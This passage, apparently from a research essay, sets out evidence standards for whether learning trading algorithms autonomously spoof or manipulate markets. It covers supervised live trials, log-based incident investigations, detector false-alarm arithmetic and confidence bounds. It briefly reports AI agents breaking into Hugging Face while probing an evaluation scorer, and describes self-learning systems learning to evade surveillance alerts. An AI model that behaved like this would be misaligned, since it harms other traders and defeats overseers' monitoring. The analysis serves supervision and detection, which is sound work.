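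This audit can't detect spoofing. Colluders fail it because they pass up profits they could have made, but a successful spoofer passes up very little and might get an excellent score.

### A live trial with small stakes

The most direct test of whether an algorithm can learn to manipulate a real market is to let one trade there under supervision. Researchers have already tested whether live traders react to orders that carry no information, which is a necessary condition for such manipulation.

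Krafft, Della Penna and Pentland (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Cryptocurrency Market Dynamics*, ran bots for six months in 2015 on Cryptsy, a cryptocurrency exchange. In 310,222 trials held at random times, a bot bought a tiny amount of one of 217 coins, sold a tiny amount, or did nothing. Each trade cost less than a penny. Fifteen minutes after a bot bought, the latest trade was a purchase 30 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the bot had done nothing. Other traders bought 83 bitcoins' worth more after the bots' purchases than after the bots did nothing, although the bots' purchases totalled only about 0.14 bitcoins. That difference depends heavily on a few very large trades. The effect on the direction of trading had disappeared after half an hour, and the bots' sales didn't lead others to sell.

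The bots affected prices as well as trading, since a purchase usually raised the last price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) measured how long such an effect lasts, using 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. In each market, the researchers randomly chose to raise the estimated probability by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but a difference was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move. Most of the experiment used a currency that winners could only donate to charity, but the results were similar in later markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars.

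Both experiments used real trades, so they are more relevant to trade-based manipulation than to spoofing. Rasooly and Rozzi describe an experiment closer to spoofing, in which Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds seems to have disappeared within about 20 minutes.

People designed the orders in all three experiments, so no algorithm could learn from how the market reacted. Their random assignment is still worth copying. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that it is hard to judge whether past manipulators succeeded, because nobody knows what prices would have done without them.

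A trial could test whether an algorithm that starts out trading honestly learns to manipulate the market. The firm would randomly divide 200 stocks between two copies of the algorithm, one that keeps learning from its live orders and one that doesn't. After six months, a supervisor would compare how often each copy posts and cancels large orders, and how much it earns from other traders' reactions. Because the stocks are assigned at random, the firm's choice of when to turn learning on can't explain a difference between the copies.

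If suspicious sequences spread only in the shares where the algorithm keeps learning, and they make money by misleading other traders, that would be evidence that an algorithm can learn manipulation in live trading. The main rival explanation is that the algorithm learned to quote faster. The supervisor could check this by retraining the final model in the altered simulator.

If nothing changed, that would weaken the claim, perhaps only slightly, because small orders might not influence other traders and six months might be too short for the algorithm to learn.

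Traders who don't know about the trial also have an ethical claim not to lose money to it. Krafft and colleagues kept their trades tiny, and Rasooly and Rozzi had approval from an ethics board at the Paris School of Economics. A spoofing trial can't be quite as harmless, because some false orders have to reach the exchange. If a filter stopped them all, the algorithm couldn't learn from the market's reaction. The firm could limit the damage by capping its trading, compensating the traders it misled, and stopping after an agreed number of suspicious sequences.

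The legal problem may be harder, because a firm that runs a trial to see whether its algorithm will spoof can't easily claim that it didn't expect spoofing. American prosecutors might argue that the firm intended it, and the European rule on misleading signals doesn't require intent. A supervisor could promise not to act, but that promise probably wouldn't bind foreign authorities or traders who sue.

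An exchange could avoid some of these problems by running a separate session, with real money, for members who agree to trade against algorithms that may deceive them. Warned traders would probably be harder to fool, so successful manipulation would be convincing evidence. If the algorithms failed, the warning might be the reason.

British regulators already supervise live tests of AI. The FCA (2026) chose eight more firms, including Barclays and UBS, for its AI Live Testing programme. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the tests take place in a controlled live-market setting with real customers. The listed uses include payments by AI agents, credit scoring and money-laundering checks, but not trading algorithms. Testing began in April 2026 and was due to finish by the end of the year, with an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA could use a similar arrangement for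 execution algorithms, starting with honest strategies to find out how strongly real traders react.

### Investigating incidents with full logs

A trial can't show whether manipulation has already happened at a firm. To find that out, someone with access to both the trading records and the model has to investigate a suspicious incident.

Investigators would need the firm's orders on every exchange it used, its staff messages, and the model details that trading records leave out. They could then load the saved model, give it the recorded inputs, and check whether it produces the same orders. If it doesn't, the logs are incomplete or wrong. They could also work backwards through earlier versions to find the update after which the false orders began.

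Suppose the false orders began in version 212, after a run of trades in which large bids happened to raise the price. Suppose also that the model ranks these bids highly only when it has shares to sell, and that nobody at the firm had asked for them. That would be strong evidence of autonomous manipulation. The evidence would be much weaker if an employee had also added a rule to version 212 to "show size on the opposite side".

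The main rival explanation is that a person wanted the manipulation and left little evidence. An employee might never mention spoofing but choose a reward for the algorithm that makes it likely, or notice the false bids and let them continue because they are profitable. In the second case, the algorithm was acting on its own only until the employee noticed. Investigators therefore need to know when staff saw the behaviour as well as when it began, and they should not rely on logs that staff can edit.

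Records of an agent's behaviour and reasoning can help investigators work out what it was trying to do, as a case outside finance shows. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR studied their behaviour and reasoning and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A list of the computers they entered would not have been enough to establish this. But a language model's written reasoning may not reflect why it acts, so investigators of a trading agent should also change its inputs and see whether its orders change.

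Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose monitoring trading models permanently instead of waiting for an incident. A software module beside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds, and the firm would collect the modules' records. Regulators would run their own software on anonymised data from many firms to look for collusion, and independent auditors would check the system. In their case study, the system isolates a spoofing algorithm in real time.

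Such a module would also destroy some evidence if it only blocked the orders, so the firm should record every blocked attempt and the model version that made it. These records would help show what the algorithm had learned, even though the blocked orders misled no one.

### Why most alerts would be false

An investigation of known incidents can't establish how common manipulation is, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed. Running a detector over all trading and counting the alerts could also give a badly misleading estimate.

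Suppose that 1 algorithm-day in 1,000 is manipulative, where an algorithm-day is one algorithm trading for one day. A detector catches 90 per cent of the manipulative days and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the honest ones. All these figures are invented. In 100,000 algorithm-days, the results are:

| | Number of days | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 999 |
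| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

About 8 per cent of the alerts (90 of 1,089) are true. Counting every alert as a case would overestimate the rate of manipulation about elevenfold.

Catching more of the real cases would barely help, because even a detector that caught all 100 would be right in only 9 per cent of its alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise that figure to 47 per cent. Byrd's detector raised far fewer false alarms than this in his simulated market, but real market makers have many more legitimate reasons to cancel orders than his simplified traders did.

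A supervisor who knew both error rates could correct the count:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{alert rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

With the invented figures, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is correct. But if the supervisor thought the false-alarm rate was 1.05 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the estimate would fall by more than half. When manipulation is rare, a tiny error in the false-alarm rate can therefore cause a large error in the estimate.

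A better study would fully investigate random samples of the detector's alerts and of the days without alerts. The first sample would show how often the alerts are right, and the second would show what the detector misses. The investigation could include retraining the model in an altered market. Running a second, similar detector would not help much, because both detectors would probably mistake the same market makers for spoofers.

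A case in India shows that an alert can come long before an investigation ends. Chakraborty and Bhatia, in *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud*, report that India's securities regulator, SEBI, acted against a JPMorgan unit six days after the regulator's systems flagged suspicious activity in a new closing auction, according to an unnamed source. An alert from machine-learning tools was one of several factors in the case. SEBI impounded the alleged gains and later lifted the trading ban, but the investigation continued. Chakraborty and Bhatia don't suggest that an algorithm had learned the alleged conduct.

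### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose instead that investigators examine 300 algorithm-months and find no manipulation at all. (These figures are also invented.) The true rate could still be above zero. If it were $p$ per month, and the months were independent, the chance of finding no case would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

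$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The study can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, manipulation rates above about 1 per cent a month. At that rate, 1,000 algorithms would still produce about ten cases a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 algorithm-months without a case.

This calculation assumes that the investigators find every case. If they find only half, the chance of finding none is $(1-0.5p)^{300}$, and the upper bound rises to about 2 per cent. Supervisors could estimate the detection rate by planting known examples in the data and counting how many the investigators find. However, planted examples cover only the kinds of manipulation that someone has already thought of.

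The months may not be independent either. If the data come from 25 algorithms that each traded for a year, an algorithm that did not manipulate the market in January probably did not in February. In the extreme case where each algorithm either manipulates all year or never does, the study has only 25 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 11 per cent of algorithms. Copies of one supplier's program may also provide little more information than a single copy.

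### Why old data may not cover newer systems

A long, careful study of past trading could find no manipulation and still reveal little about the systems now in use, because most of its data might come from models that only predicted prices or from algorithms with fixed rules. Neither kind could learn to manipulate markets from the effects of its own orders.

Suppose that only 15 of the same invented 300 algorithm-months came from systems that choose their own orders and keep learning while they trade. With no cases in those 15 months, the 95 per cent upper bound for these systems is about 18 per cent a month, compared with 1 per cent for all 300 months. Another thousand months of fixed-rule trading would lower the overall bound but not the bound for these systems.

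Language models make the problem worse because firms can adopt them quickly and they may already have learned manipulative tactics from their training text. In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that posed a systemic risk, but it warned that the risks could rise rapidly, Reuters reported. Robinhood opened its platform to agents the following month, so a study of market data up to 2025 would miss the agents its customers have connected since.

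Manipulation by newer systems may also be harder to detect. In the AFM's worst-case scenario for ten years from now, self-learning systems work out which behaviour triggers alerts and which trading patterns are easiest to justify. A milder version could arise sooner if firms train their algorithms to avoid a particular detector, since some algorithms may then learn manipulation that the detector misses. Supervisors should therefore measure the rate of manipulation with a detector that firms haven't used in training.

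An old study that found manipulation could also overstate today's risk if firms have added better safeguards since the data were collected. A supervisor could deal with both problems by drawing a new random sample every year and reporting results separately for each type of system.

### The least evidence that would be enough

| Question | Least evidence that would answer it | Evidence that falls short |
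|---|---|---|
| Can a learning algorithm come to manipulate a live market? | One supervised trial in which manipulative orders spread only where the algorithm kept learning, and a retraining test shows that they depended on misleading others. One confirmed incident at a firm would also do. | Simulations alone, or live traders' reactions to orders that people designed |
| Has it happened? | One incident whose logs show that the orders profited by misleading others, that a learning system chose them for that reason, and that nobody had designed, requested or intended the strategy | An alert, or order records without the model that produced them |
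| How common is it? | A sufficiently large random sample from a complete list of the learning systems now in use, with full investigations and measured rates of missed cases and false alarms | A count of alerts or known incidents, or a clean record from older systems |
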